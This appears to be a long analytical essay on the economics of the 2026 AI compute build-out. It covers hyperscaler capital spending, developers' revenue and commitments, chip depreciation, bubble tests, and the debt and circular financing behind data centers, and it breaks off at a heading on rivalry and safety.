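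Spare compute is much more expensive than spare fiber. The thousandth chip costs about as much as the first, so an AI company has less reason to buy chips it may never use than a telecom company had to lay extra conduits. Buildings and power connections are more like trenches, because expanding them later can be slow and costly. They also last longer than chips, so overbuilding them is easier to justify than buying spare chips.

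The largest AI investors are stronger financially than most telecom newcomers were. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, find that revenue and profit margins provide substantial support for the largest AI infrastructure companies, but that conditions are more fragile among highly valued developers and speculative data center projects. Meta or Alphabet could pay for an idle data center out of advertising profits. A developer that has promised to rent one for many years, or a landlord that has borrowed to build it, is in much the same position as a fiber company in 2000 and needs customers to arrive on time.

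## AI compute investment through 2026: spending, revenue and use

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $27 billion in the same quarter. The comparison is crude, because the four companies also use their data centers for search, advertising and other cloud services, and a data center should earn money for years. Whether the spending can pay off depends on how much revenue each year of building has to bring in and how long the chips stay valuable.

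### Spending by the largest companies

Fitzgerald (2026) collected the four companies' latest figures and forecasts from their October earnings reports in *Follow the CAPEX*. Alphabet's 2025 figure in the table comes from *Alphabet Forecasts 97% CapEx Surge to $175–185B for AI Buildout, Shares Fall*, and the other 2025 figures come from the companies' own results.

| Company | 2025 capex | Third quarter of 2026 | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
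|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $131 billion | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $91.4 billion | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $118 billion | About $45 billion | More than $140 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | About $72 billion | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

*Microsoft's third-quarter figure is what remains of the four companies' combined total, and its January forecast is Fitzgerald's estimate. Some figures include equipment on finance leases, which work much like buying on credit.*

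The four companies together expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, about three-quarters more than in 2025. None has given a figure for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely.

Oracle is harder to compare because its financial year ends in May. It spent about $21 billion in the year to May 2025 and planned to spend about $50 billion the next year. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, adds Oracle and SpaceX to the other four companies and finds that the six were spending at an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter of 2026. Subtracting the other four companies' spending and SpaceX's $19.6 billion from that quarter's total would leave roughly $20 billion for Oracle.

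Klein puts US business spending on computers, telecom equipment and data center buildings at 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a stable average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. The increase of 1.2 percentage points is a better measure of the AI boom than the full 2.5%, since companies were buying computers long before ChatGPT. Spending on railways reached 7.3% of Britain's GDP at its peak in 1847, so the AI boom is much smaller by this measure, though chips need replacing far sooner than railways did.

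Chinese companies spend far less. Alibaba pledged in February 2025 to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026. Both companies may have raised their plans since, but Amazon spent more in the third quarter of 2026 than these two amounts combined.

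### Promises to pay for capacity that doesn't exist yet

Capex only counts capacity that companies have begun to pay for. Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion to buying or leasing more, nearly all of it compute and infrastructure (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). The total includes about $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. It excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

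These payments stretch over about two decades. Spread evenly, the $895 billion would come to about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Much of it will probably fall due sooner, because Anthropic leases its chips for only five years at a time.

OpenAI's $856 billion compute target is weaker than a commitment because OpenAI can change it without breaking a contract. SpaceX has published no forecast, but analysts expect its capital spending to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in its 2028 financial year (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Those figures include rockets and satellites, but AI accounted for $16.4 billion of the $19.6 billion SpaceX spent in the third quarter.

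Suppliers have also made commitments. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not begun. Adding these to Anthropic's $895 billion would count some of the same capacity twice, because Alphabet must buy chips and power to provide the cloud services Anthropic has ordered. But Alphabet would still owe its own suppliers if Anthropic couldn't pay.

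### Revenue and losses

Anthropic and OpenAI have both been growing very fast. The table combines Rijo's figures for Anthropic with Dina's (2026) figures for OpenAI, from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
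| Growth in the second quarter | 144% | 18% |
| Growth in the third quarter | 47% | Almost 50% |
| Operating result, third quarter | $0.6 billion loss | Not reported on this basis |
| Adjusted operating result, third quarter | About $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose by about 75% in the second quarter and 48% in the third. Anthropic's growth slowed more sharply than the combined figure, while OpenAI's sped up. Anthropic may have lost some growth to OpenAI and some to falling prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's growth by about $600 million. If customers had bought just as much at the higher prices, its revenue would have risen by 52%.

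OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. This difference in accounting makes the gap between their revenues look larger than it is.

The adjusted results look better than the full ones because both companies leave out share-based pay. At OpenAI, that cost was $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Including it would bring OpenAI's loss to about $13.5 billion. On the adjusted measure, OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter, because its revenue grew faster than its costs in percentage terms, but its loss in dollars is still growing.

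SpaceX's AI business took in $7.6 billion in the quarter, but much of that came from other developers. At full monthly rates, its leases to Anthropic and Alphabet would bring in about $6.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic pays SpaceX with money from its own customers and investors, so adding SpaceX's AI revenue to Anthropic's would count some of the same dollars twice.

EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reports the telecom analyst Craig Moffett's argument that businesses outside the technology sector ultimately have to pay for the AI boom. It adds that SpaceX's filing doesn't show how much of its AI revenue comes from such businesses. There is some evidence that they are starting to pay. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that its business with companies doubled in the third quarter and now brings in more than half of its revenue.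 Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each paid it at least $100,000 over the previous year. But some of those customers are software companies that resell AI and may be spending their investors' money.

### What a gigawatt has to earn

Industry estimates of the cost of building one gigawatt of AI capacity vary, but $50 billion is a common round figure. Alphabet puts about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending into servers and networking and 35% into data centers. At the same split, a company spending $50 billion would put $32.5 billion into equipment and $17.5 billion into buildings and power.

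The owner needs about $11 billion a year in rent if the equipment lasts six years and the buildings 20, investors want a 10% return, and electricity, staff and repairs cost $1.5 billion a year. An asset that costs P and lasts n years has to bring in Pr/(1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) each year to repay its cost and earn a return of r. That comes to $7.5 billion a year for the equipment and $2.1 billion for the buildings, and running costs make up the rest.

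A developer that rents the whole gigawatt has to earn more than that, because it also pays researchers and sales staff and wants to make a profit. If it spends 60% of its revenue on compute, leaving a 40% margin, it needs revenue of $18.4 billion a year. The 60% figure is a reasonable assumption for a developer that is roughly breaking even, since Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was 55% to 74% of its revenue, depending on which of the two published totals is used.

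The four largest hyperscalers expect to spend $730 billion in 2026, which would buy 14.6 such gigawatts and require about $270 billion of AI revenue a year. In the third quarter, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue at an annual rate of $108 billion. If that revenue kept growing by 48% a quarter, it would pass $270 billion within nine months. But if the hyperscalers spend $1 trillion in 2027, that spending will require another $370 billion of revenue a year.

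This calculation overstates the gap in some ways. Part of the $730 billion pays for warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and advertising systems, and many other companies sell AI services. Google's cloud revenue alone rose 103% to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, as EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026) reports, although that figure includes payments from Anthropic. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out everything the companies built before the single year it covers.

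The research firm Gartner used a different method and found a similarly large gap. It estimates that data center owners will need $8.5 trillion through 2030, while AI-linked revenue will reach at most $3.6 trillion, EconoTimes reports. A forecast that far ahead depends almost entirely on assumed growth. Few forecasters would have predicted that Anthropic's quarterly revenue would be 12 times as high a year later.

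### How long chips keep their value

Alphabet uses the same six-year life as the example for its servers and networking equipment. A company spreads a server's cost over its expected life, so $32.5 billion of equipment reduces reported profit by $5.4 billion a year over six years or by $10.8 billion a year over three. The choice of lifespan changes when the cost appears in the accounts but not how much cash the company has spent.

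Companies disagree about how many years of useful life to assume when they depreciate servers. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of development in AI, while Meta raised its estimate for most of its servers to five and a half. In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry argued that AI chips are useful for only two or three years, and estimated that large technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

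Older chips rented for more than Burry's argument would suggest. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said the same month that its Nvidia A100 chips, a model from 2020, were fully booked, and that when the first contract for a batch of newer H100 chips ended, it rented them out again at within 5% of the original price. CoreWeave had an interest in saying this, because its own accounts assume that chips last six years. The prices also come from a time of shortage, when customers who can't get the newest chips will pay well for old ones.

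A chip can outlast the models it runs, because a developer can run its next model on the same hardware. But newer chips that do more work with the same electricity and space can make an old chip obsolete. If power is scarce, an owner may replace chips that still work, because newer ones would bring in more revenue from the same grid connection.

The table shows how the life of the equipment changes the example. In the last row, the equipment runs for six years, but its rent falls by 25% a year as better chips arrive.

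| Equipment life | Rent the owner needs per year | Revenue the developer needs per year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | $9.6 billion | $16.1 billion |
| 6 years | $11.0 billion | $18.4 billion |
| 5 years | $12.1 billion | $20.2 billion |
| 3 years | $16.6 billion | $27.7 billion |
| 6 years, with falling rent | $16.2 billion in the first year | $27.0 billion in the first year |

The companies' accounts differ mainly over whether equipment lasts five or six years, and assuming five instead of six raises the required revenue by only 10%. A three-year life would raise it by half, which is a larger effect than that of a higher cost of capital. If investors wanted a 15% return instead of 10%, a developer using six-year equipment would need $21.5 billion in revenue a year.

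Both sides of the dispute could be partly right. In the last row, the chips are still running after six years, as Alphabet assumes, but they earn less than a quarter of their original rent. The owner therefore has to earn most of its money early, almost as if the chips lasted only three years. The question turns on how much rent old chips earn, not just on whether they still work or have customers, and a few contracts signed during a shortage can't show what that rent will be in 2030.

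### Signs of shortage

Anthropic's accounts contain some of the clearest evidence that compute is scarce. The company made an operating loss in the third quarter partly because it bought $5 billion of compute at short notice. It said such compute "currently costs significantly more" than similar compute under its multi-year contracts. If many chips were idle, their owners would offer short-term customers discounts.

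Suppliers report shortages too. Klein describes tight supplies of AI chips and memory, and says rising investment has spread to companies further up the supply chain. EconoTimes reports that Intel couldn't meet demand because it was short of memory, packaging (the step that assembles finished chips) and other components.

Usage limits are another sign that chips are in short supply, though a weaker one. Anthropic introduced weekly limits for subscribers in August 2025, which mostly affected heavy users of its coding tool. A developer may set such limits because it is short of chips, or because a few customers on a fixed monthly price use far more than they pay for.

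Nvidia's rapidly growing sales show that companies want more chips, but not that anyone is using them, because Nvidia gets paid when it delivers a chip.

High occupancy also doesn't rule out overbuilding. In the break-even example, an owner needs $11 billion a year to justify building a gigawatt of capacity, but once built it costs only $1.5 billion a year to run. The owner would rather accept $3 billion a year in rent than leave it empty. Excess capacity could therefore show up first as falling rents in full data centers. Rental prices are a better guide than occupancy to whether companies have overbuilt, and for now they suggest a shortage.

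### Signs of excess

Chips can sit idle even during a shortage. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2025 that his main problem was a lack of power and of finished buildings close to it, which could leave him with chips he couldn't plug in. At the costs in the example, leaving a gigawatt's worth of equipment without electricity wastes about $620 million a month.

Chips that sit idle waiting for power result from poor coordination, not a lack of customers, but they could add to a later surplus. If many delayed sites get power at once, chips bought over several years will enter the market together, and their owners will have to compete for customers.

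Cancelled and delayed projects are hard to interpret. In February 2025, analysts at the bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of data center capacity, which some investors took as a sign of weak demand. By October, Microsoft was telling investors it expected to be short of capacity until at least the middle of 2026. In October 2026 it cut its spending forecast by $5 billion but blamed other companies' late deliveries of capacity, which again suggests a supply problem.

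Suppliers' dependence on a few buyers is a more serious warning sign. Two direct customers accounted for 39% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter ending in July 2025. Direct customers include manufacturers that build servers for others, so this doesn't show that two companies use 39% of the chips. But most orders ultimately come from the same few hyperscalers and developers, and if one or two cut their budgets, suppliers would struggle to replace those sales.

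The hyperscalers' combined free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital spending, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. It was negative for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that Alphabet's capital spending was 121% of the cash from its operations. Companies that can't pay for new data centers out of current income depend more on investors staying optimistic, though the fall in cash flow is not evidence of idle capacity.

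### How a shortage can turn into a glut

Compute takes a year or more to arrive, so current prices mostly reflect what companies ordered one or two years ago. Suppose customers want 25 gigawatts and the industry has 20. Companies respond by ordering another 30, which will bring the total to 50 in two years. If demand grows by 60% a year, customers will want 64 gigawatts by then, and the shortage will have grown from 5 gigawatts to 14. If growth slows to 25% a year, demand will still rise by more than half, to 39 gigawatts, but 11 gigawatts of capacity will have no customers at the expected price.

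The industry in this example needs to grow 41% a year to use the capacity it has ordered. A shortage today shows that past orders were too small, but it doesn't show how much the companies have ordered since. Competition neglect, the mistake Greenwood and Hanson found among shipowners, is most tempting when every supplier sees customers waiting.

Shortages can also make demand look larger than it is. A developer that needs one gigawatt may negotiate with three landlords, expecting two to deliver late. If each landlord counts it as a customer, together they will plan for three gigawatts. The developer will then drop two deals or, if it has already signed them, try to sublet the extra capacity.

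Some customers already plan to stop paying current high prices for compute. Nolan reports that Anthropic wants to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity in its own data centers as they open. If Anthropic's cancellable lease from SpaceX counts as short-term, it could account for up to $3.75 billion of the $5 billion. SpaceX has been expanding its data centers to serve customers like Anthropic. If Anthropic ended the lease, SpaceX would need to find other customers or use the chips for its own Grok models.

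Efficiency gains could also free up much capacity. Meta expects to make its Muse AI more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If most of that gain comes from using less compute per request, usage would have to rise about tenfold to keep the same chips busy. AI companies have often found that much cheaper models attract many more users or make more demanding work affordable, so a surplus is not inevitable. But a hyperscaler that planned its 2028 capacity using 2026 compute needs per request could be wrong by a large factor, even if it predicted the number of users correctly.

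Some of the capacity is still several years away. Meta will begin paying for two large leased sites in Texas and Louisiana in 2028 and 2029, so strong demand in late 2026 is only weak evidence of how heavily those sites will be used.

### What a test for a bubble can detect

In the most widely used formal tests for bubbles in share prices, economists check for *explosive* growth, in which the price moves away from its normal level faster and faster. Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu developed the standard version in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles* (2015).

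Their test estimates how the change in a price from one period to the next depends on the price's current level. In its simplest form, the equation is yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = α + βyₜ₋₁ + εₜ, where y is the logarithm of the price or of its ratio to dividends, α is a constant and εₜ is random noise. If β is zero, past gains don't predict further gains, which is how share prices normally behave. If β is above zero, gains tend to lead to further gains. With a β of 0.03 and monthly data, and ignoring the noise, a gap between y and its normal level would grow by about 43% in a year.

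A test that covers all the data at once can miss a bubble that grows and crashes within the period. Phillips, Shi and Yu therefore repeat the estimate over many windows with different start and end dates and take the highest result. They compare it with the results that ordinary random prices would produce, because the highest of many estimates will often be high by chance.

Explosive prices alone don't prove that investors are irrational, because prices may be following profits that are also growing explosively. Researchers therefore prefer to test prices relative to dividends or earnings. Irrational pricing is still hard to identify in AI. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose more than twelvefold in a year, and dividends are a poor guide to companies that are putting nearly all their cash into data centers. OpenAI has no listed shares to test, and Anthropic has little or no trading history.

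The tests are also little help in predicting when a boom will end or how far prices will fall. In an earlier paper, *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq* (2011), Phillips, Yangru Wu and Yu applied a similar method to the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares and dated the start of its explosive growth to 1995. The index rose about fivefold from mid-1995 to its peak in March 2000. At its lowest point after the crash, in October 2002, it was still higher than in mid-1995.

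Physical overbuilding and overpriced shares can occur separately. Investors might pay far too much for shares in a company whose data centers are full and profitable. They might also value a chipmaker correctly while its customers overbuild, because the chipmaker keeps the money from chips that later sit idle. A positive test on Nvidia's shares would therefore be evidence about investors' expectations of Nvidia's profits, and only indirect evidence about whether customers need the chips.

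Share prices can still affect how much companies build, since high prices make it easier to raise money. But share prices and construction don't move together closely enough to use one to measure the other. For example, a bubble test on British railway shares at the end of 1847 would have shown falling prices when railway construction was at its peak.

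## Borrowing and circular deals in the AI build-out

Companies are paying for a growing share of AI data centers with borrowed money, which gives lenders some power over which developers' projects get built. In the autumn of 2026, lenders demanded better terms and some weaker borrowers shelved their plans, but the largest technology companies could still raise tens of billions of dollars in a week.

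### From company cash to borrowed money

Large technology companies used to carry much less debt than other firms and pay for most of their investment out of profits. Those profits no longer cover their AI spending, as Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) explain in *Financing the AI boom*. The private credit figure below comes from the same paper, and the bond figures come from Lee (2026), in *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가*, and 董, in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*.

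| Type of borrowing | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI-related bonds of all kinds | About $450 billion sold by early September 2026, twice the total for 2025 |
| Hyperscalers' investment-grade bonds | Almost $160 billion sold in 2026 by early autumn |
| High-yield bonds for AI projects | About $55 billion sold in 2026 by early autumn |
| Private credit to AI-related companies | More than $200 billion outstanding around the end of 2025 |

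*The definitions differ and some rows overlap, so the amounts can't be added up.*

Private credit consists of loans that investment funds negotiate directly with borrowers and usually hold until they are repaid. AI-related companies' share of these loans has grown from less than 1% to almost 8%, and Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that loans to these companies could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030.

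*Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) reports that a rising share of the money also comes through complex off-balance-sheet arrangements. Typically, investors set up a special-purpose company that owns one data center, borrows to build it and rents it to a hyperscaler, which owes only the rent. Many of these leases have exit clauses, according to 张's *国际清算银行：AI泡沫与“循环融资”崩塌，或成全球金融体系最大风险之一*. If a building needs 20 years of rent to pay for itself and the tenant can leave after five, the owner and its lenders bear the risk of weak demand for the other 15.

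Borrowing makes an optimistic forecast much more attractive. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion and earns 12%, or $1.2 billion, a year after running costs. If the owners borrow $8 billion at 8%, they pay $640 million in interest and keep $560 million, a 28% return on the $2 billion they put in. But if the data center earns only 6%, its income doesn't cover the interest.

Higher interest rates make borrowing much less attractive. At a rate of 11%, the owners' return falls from 28% to 16% even if the forecast is right, and at 12% they gain nothing by borrowing. 董 reports that financing costs had already brought some projects close to break-even.

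### A data center in New Mexico

Project Jupiter is a planned data center in New Mexico. It belongs to Stargate, a $500 billion building program led by OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. The financing works like this:

1. OpenAI orders computing capacity from Oracle.
2. Oracle agrees to lease the data center from its developer, a company owned by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital.
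3. The developer uses Oracle's promise to borrow about $18 billion from some 20 banks.
4. The banks try to sell part of the loan to other investors, which frees them to lend again.

Oracle's rent is the main security for the loan. Lenders in such deals usually also have a claim on the site, but a half-built data center is worth little without electricity or a tenant.

In the summer of 2026, New Mexico's land commissioner rejected part of the project's plans (Peck, 2026, *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*). The project's power supply was also delayed. In September, Oracle sent the developer a *force majeure* notice, citing events outside its control and reserving the right to delay payment. Oracle says the project is on schedule. According to 董, a person familiar with the loan said Oracle would owe rent even if the site never got power.

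If OpenAI needs less compute than it expected, Oracle still owes the rent, so Oracle's shareholders lose first. The banks lose only if Oracle can't pay or the lease allows it to stop. Suppose Oracle stops paying, the developer's owners have put in $2 billion on top of the $18 billion loan, and the site is worth $12 billion without Oracle. The owners would lose their $2 billion and the banks would lose $6 billion, a third of the loan.

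Banks can lose money on a loan long before the borrower defaults. By mid-September, banks were offering the Jupiter loan at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar and still struggling to sell it, according to 高, in *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*. They had to keep more of the debt than they had planned, which leaves a bank less room to finance the next data center, even if the project is a good one.

Oracle's own bonds due in 2055 traded at 77 cents on the dollar after the notice. A 30-year bond that pays 6% would yield about 8% at that price. Some of the discount reflects higher interest rates, which lower the price of any long-term bond.

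### When a supplier finances its customer

In a circular deal, the supplier also provides its customer with money or a guarantee. Lee describes one in Ohio, where SB Energy, a SoftBank affiliate, is developing a data center for OpenAI. SoftBank sold bonds in September 2026 and sent OpenAI $10 billion on October 1. OpenAI will pay rent to SB Energy and buy chips from Nvidia, the site's only chip supplier. Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI and has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's obligations for the site.

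If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would lose a customer and an investment, and would also have to pay under the guarantee. SoftBank would lose its investment and its affiliate would lose OpenAI as a tenant, but SoftBank would still owe its bondholders.

Press reports about such deals can exaggerate their size. Francis, in *Is there an AI bubble?*, notes that the $600 billion of Nvidia financing for OpenAI reported in July became the $105 billion guarantee in August. The signed terms can also be hard to judge. *The Circle at the Gate* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) says that the guarantee ends at a certain credit rating, which Nvidia blacked out in its public filing.

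Critics argue that these deals make demand look larger than it is. Zitron (2026), in *The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing (Part Two)*, traces money from Nvidia to OpenAI, to the cloud companies that rent Nvidia chips to OpenAI, to server manufacturers, and back to Nvidia.

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and owns a stake it bought for $10 billion, but its cash has fallen by only $3 billion. It may therefore be willing to finance a developer that no outside investor would finance.

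But if chips are scarce and another customer would have paid $10 billion for the same ones, the investment costs the chipmaker the full $10 billion and adds no sales. It only affects who gets the chips. This is closer to the situation in late 2026, so removing circular deals might affect Nvidia's sales less than it affects which developers expand. Once the shortage ends, the same deals could hide a fall in demand.

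A guarantee is riskier for the supplier than it looks. It costs nothing until the customer fails, but then the supplier has to pay cash, probably when its own sales are falling too.

Circular deals can also be ordinary supplier credit. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) points out that suppliers see how heavily a customer uses their products and how quickly it is growing, which outside lenders can't easily observe. A supplier that risks its own money has a reason to use that information well. But a chipmaker may know that a developer's chips are busy without knowing whether the developer's users will keep paying.

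Frost and colleagues examined 972 investment relationships among AI companies from 2021 to 2025. Deals involving other AI companies accounted for 55% of the money invested in AI companies. In 16% of the deals between AI companies, which made up 46% of the value of those deals, the investor and the target also traded with each other. Most of these investors were suppliers to the companies they invested in.

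The 46% figure overstates how much money suppliers and customers put in. If a chipmaker contributes $1 billion to a $20 billion funding round, the whole $20 billion counts as circular. Large rounds also have more investors, so they are more likely to include a supplier. That could explain much of the gap between 16% and 46%.

OpenAI's revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 is evidence that its demand for compute isn't funded only by its suppliers. But in a July presentation described by 高, OpenAI forecast that from 2026 to 2030 it would spend $278 billion more than it took in, even with annual revenue rising from $36 billion to $350 billion. If revenue in 2030 alone were a fifth below forecast, OpenAI would have to find another $70 billion or cut its spending.

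Circular deals can also make it hard to know who owns what. BIS officials warned of the "same asset being pledged multiple times", according to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026). Two lenders might each count on selling the same chips if the borrower fails. One developer's overconfidence could then cause losses for lenders who thought they were protected.

### Lenders become more cautious

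Bond investors began to demand higher returns before the Oracle notice. Since July, all four high-yield data center bond deals had sold at a discount, compared with three of ten in the previous 12 months, according to 董. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner building a data center for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar, with a 7.875% interest rate. Meta is a very safe tenant, so investors probably worried more about whether CleanSpark could finish the building.

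Société Générale, Sumitomo Mitsui and MUFG, three large banks that had helped finance earlier Stargate projects, also became more careful about data center loans. Even so, no major deal had collapsed by early October.

By the end of October, yields on some AI infrastructure debt had reached double digits, and banks were finding it harder to pass the risk to insurers and other investors, according to 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026). The cost of insuring against default by Oracle, SpaceX and Broadcom rose to levels more common for borrowers with junk ratings. Elon Musk, whose own company competes with "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips), warned that hundreds of them could fail if they couldn't raise more money.

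Oracle had little room to borrow more. S&P had cut the company's credit rating in July to one step above junk, and Cape Fear Advisors put its debt ratio at 4.4, just below the 4.5 that could lead to another downgrade. One rating agency gave SoftBank an A, while two others rated it below investment grade.

*Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (The Culled Criterion, 2026), which summarizes a Reuters report, says that some neoclouds shelved bond sales in November and that CoreWeave's bonds had fallen. A fall in technology shares and voters' opposition to data centers had made lenders more nervous. *Banks are getting nervous about lending to data center operators* (Mark, 2026) reports that lenders were looking harder at borrowers' cash flow, construction deadlines and customers' rights to leave.

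Lenders can probably counter overconfidence better by checking whether a builder's customer has the right to leave than by raising the interest rate. A builder who expects a 28% return will still borrow at 11%, while a more realistic competitor who expects 10% will drop out. Higher rates can therefore leave lenders with the most optimistic borrowers. A fund manager quoted by 董 similarly observed that many companies were racing to add capacity and cared less about what the money cost.

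The hyperscalers have even less reason to slow down. In 2026, the extra yield investors demanded on these companies' bonds rose by about 0.25 percentage points, compared with 0.04 for investment-grade companies generally. That increase adds $25 million a year to the interest on $10 billion of new debt, which is less than Amazon spent on capital projects in an average hour of the third quarter.

### How shareholders and lenders value AI companies

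Private credit funds charged AI-related companies 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, almost the same as the 6.1 points for other borrowers. Aldasoro and colleagues contrast this with AI companies' high share prices, which imply exceptional future profits. They conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risks or shareholders are overestimating the profits.

Both groups could also be right, because lenders don't share in a borrower's success. Suppose two developers each have a 10% chance of failing. If they succeed, one will be worth $5 billion and the other $50 billion. The second developer's shares should cost far more, but a lender should charge both the same interest rate.

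The comparison also involves different companies, since the average AI loan in the data was $169 million, while the most valuable AI companies borrow billions at a time. The funds were not treating these loans as safe either. A spread of 6.2 percentage points would roughly cover the losses if a tenth of borrowers failed each year and lenders recovered 40% of their money.

Shareholders and lenders agreed more closely about Oracle, whose shares had fallen 30% in 2026 by late September. They seemed further apart on the leading developers. In November investors were discussing valuing Anthropic at $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion in its share offering, according to Francis. That was well below the $2 trillion mentioned a month earlier, but above the $965 billion of its last private round. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, less than it had wanted but much more than its previous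 $852 billion.

Share offerings give investors information that could correct their optimism. Anthropic's amended filing shows that about half of its $895 billion in commitments is due before the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, about one and a half times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The lower valuation may partly reflect such disclosures, but technology shares were falling at the same time.

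Shares in Chinese developers have fallen sharply on news of rivals' progress. On July 17, Zhipu fell 28% and MiniMax 16% in Hong Kong after news about Moonshot, according to TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026). Zhipu ended the day worth HK$515 billion. It had lost about HK$205 billion ($26 billion), more than the $20 billion at which investors had valued Moonshot in the funding round described earlier. Zhipu's earlier share price was probably based on a lead that investors no longer expected to last.

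Both shares fell sharply again in October when Moonshot presented Kimi K3.1 Pro, as IT-Times' *KI-Markt im Umbruch* (2026) reports. They fell another 7% on the morning of November 23, according to 钛媒体's *港股人工智能股多数走弱，MINIMAX跌超7%*, but this time the chip companies GigaDevice and Biren fell too. Moonshot's success would not obviously hurt chipmakers, so investors may have been more worried about AI spending in general.

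Zhipu had already raised $4 billion by selling shares before these falls corrected the high prices. A lower share price makes the next data center harder to finance, but a developer is still bound by the contracts it has signed.

### Who pays for an unneeded data center

Builders can profit from bad projects if lenders are too optimistic. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion, with $2 billion from its owners and $8 billion from lenders. It has a 40% chance of being worth $15 billion and a 60% chance of being worth $4 billion. Its average value is $8.4 billion, which is less than it costs, so it isn't worth building.

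Lenders who knew those odds would have to demand $14 billion if the project succeeded to break even, leaving the owners too little to make it worthwhile. But lenders who thought the chance of success was 80% would ask for only $9 billion. The owners would then receive $6 billion if the project succeeded and nothing if it failed, an average of $2.4 billion on their $2 billion investment. They would gain from building it even if they knew the true odds, while the lenders would lose $2 billion on average.

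The same thing happens when anyone else takes on part of the loss without charging enough for it. A supplier's guarantee can make lenders assess the developer less carefully, because they expect the supplier to pay if the developer can't. The guarantee improves the lending decision only if the supplier judges the project more accurately than the lenders would have.

Pension savers may lose money on AI without having chosen to invest in it, since their savings can reach data centers through shares, bonds, insurers and private credit funds. Aldasoro and colleagues found that AI loans make up about 5% of the average private credit fund, but only about a fifth of funds have any. If that average includes the funds with none, the funds that do lend to AI companies have about 25% of their loans in AI. Such a fund would lose about 12% of its portfolio if those loans lost half their value.

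If a utility builds power plants and lines for a data center that never opens or soon closes, it may recover the remaining cost through other customers' bills. In 2025 Ohio's regulator required new data centers served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they had reserved, for up to 12 years. A rule like this discourages developers from reserving power they may not need.

A construction firm that has finished work but not been paid may have to wait with the other creditors, and may also have hired workers for projects that never start. Aldasoro and colleagues found that economic growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after earlier investment booms ended, so some of the losses would fall on people with no connection to AI.

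They judged the risks to the economy and financial system to be moderate in January 2026. By June, the BIS was warning that an AI bust could disrupt credit markets as badly as the 2008 financial crisis did. The damage would depend on how much debt there is and who owes it, since a loss that Meta could absorb might bankrupt a neocloud.

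## Whether rivalry and optimism speed up development at the expense of safety

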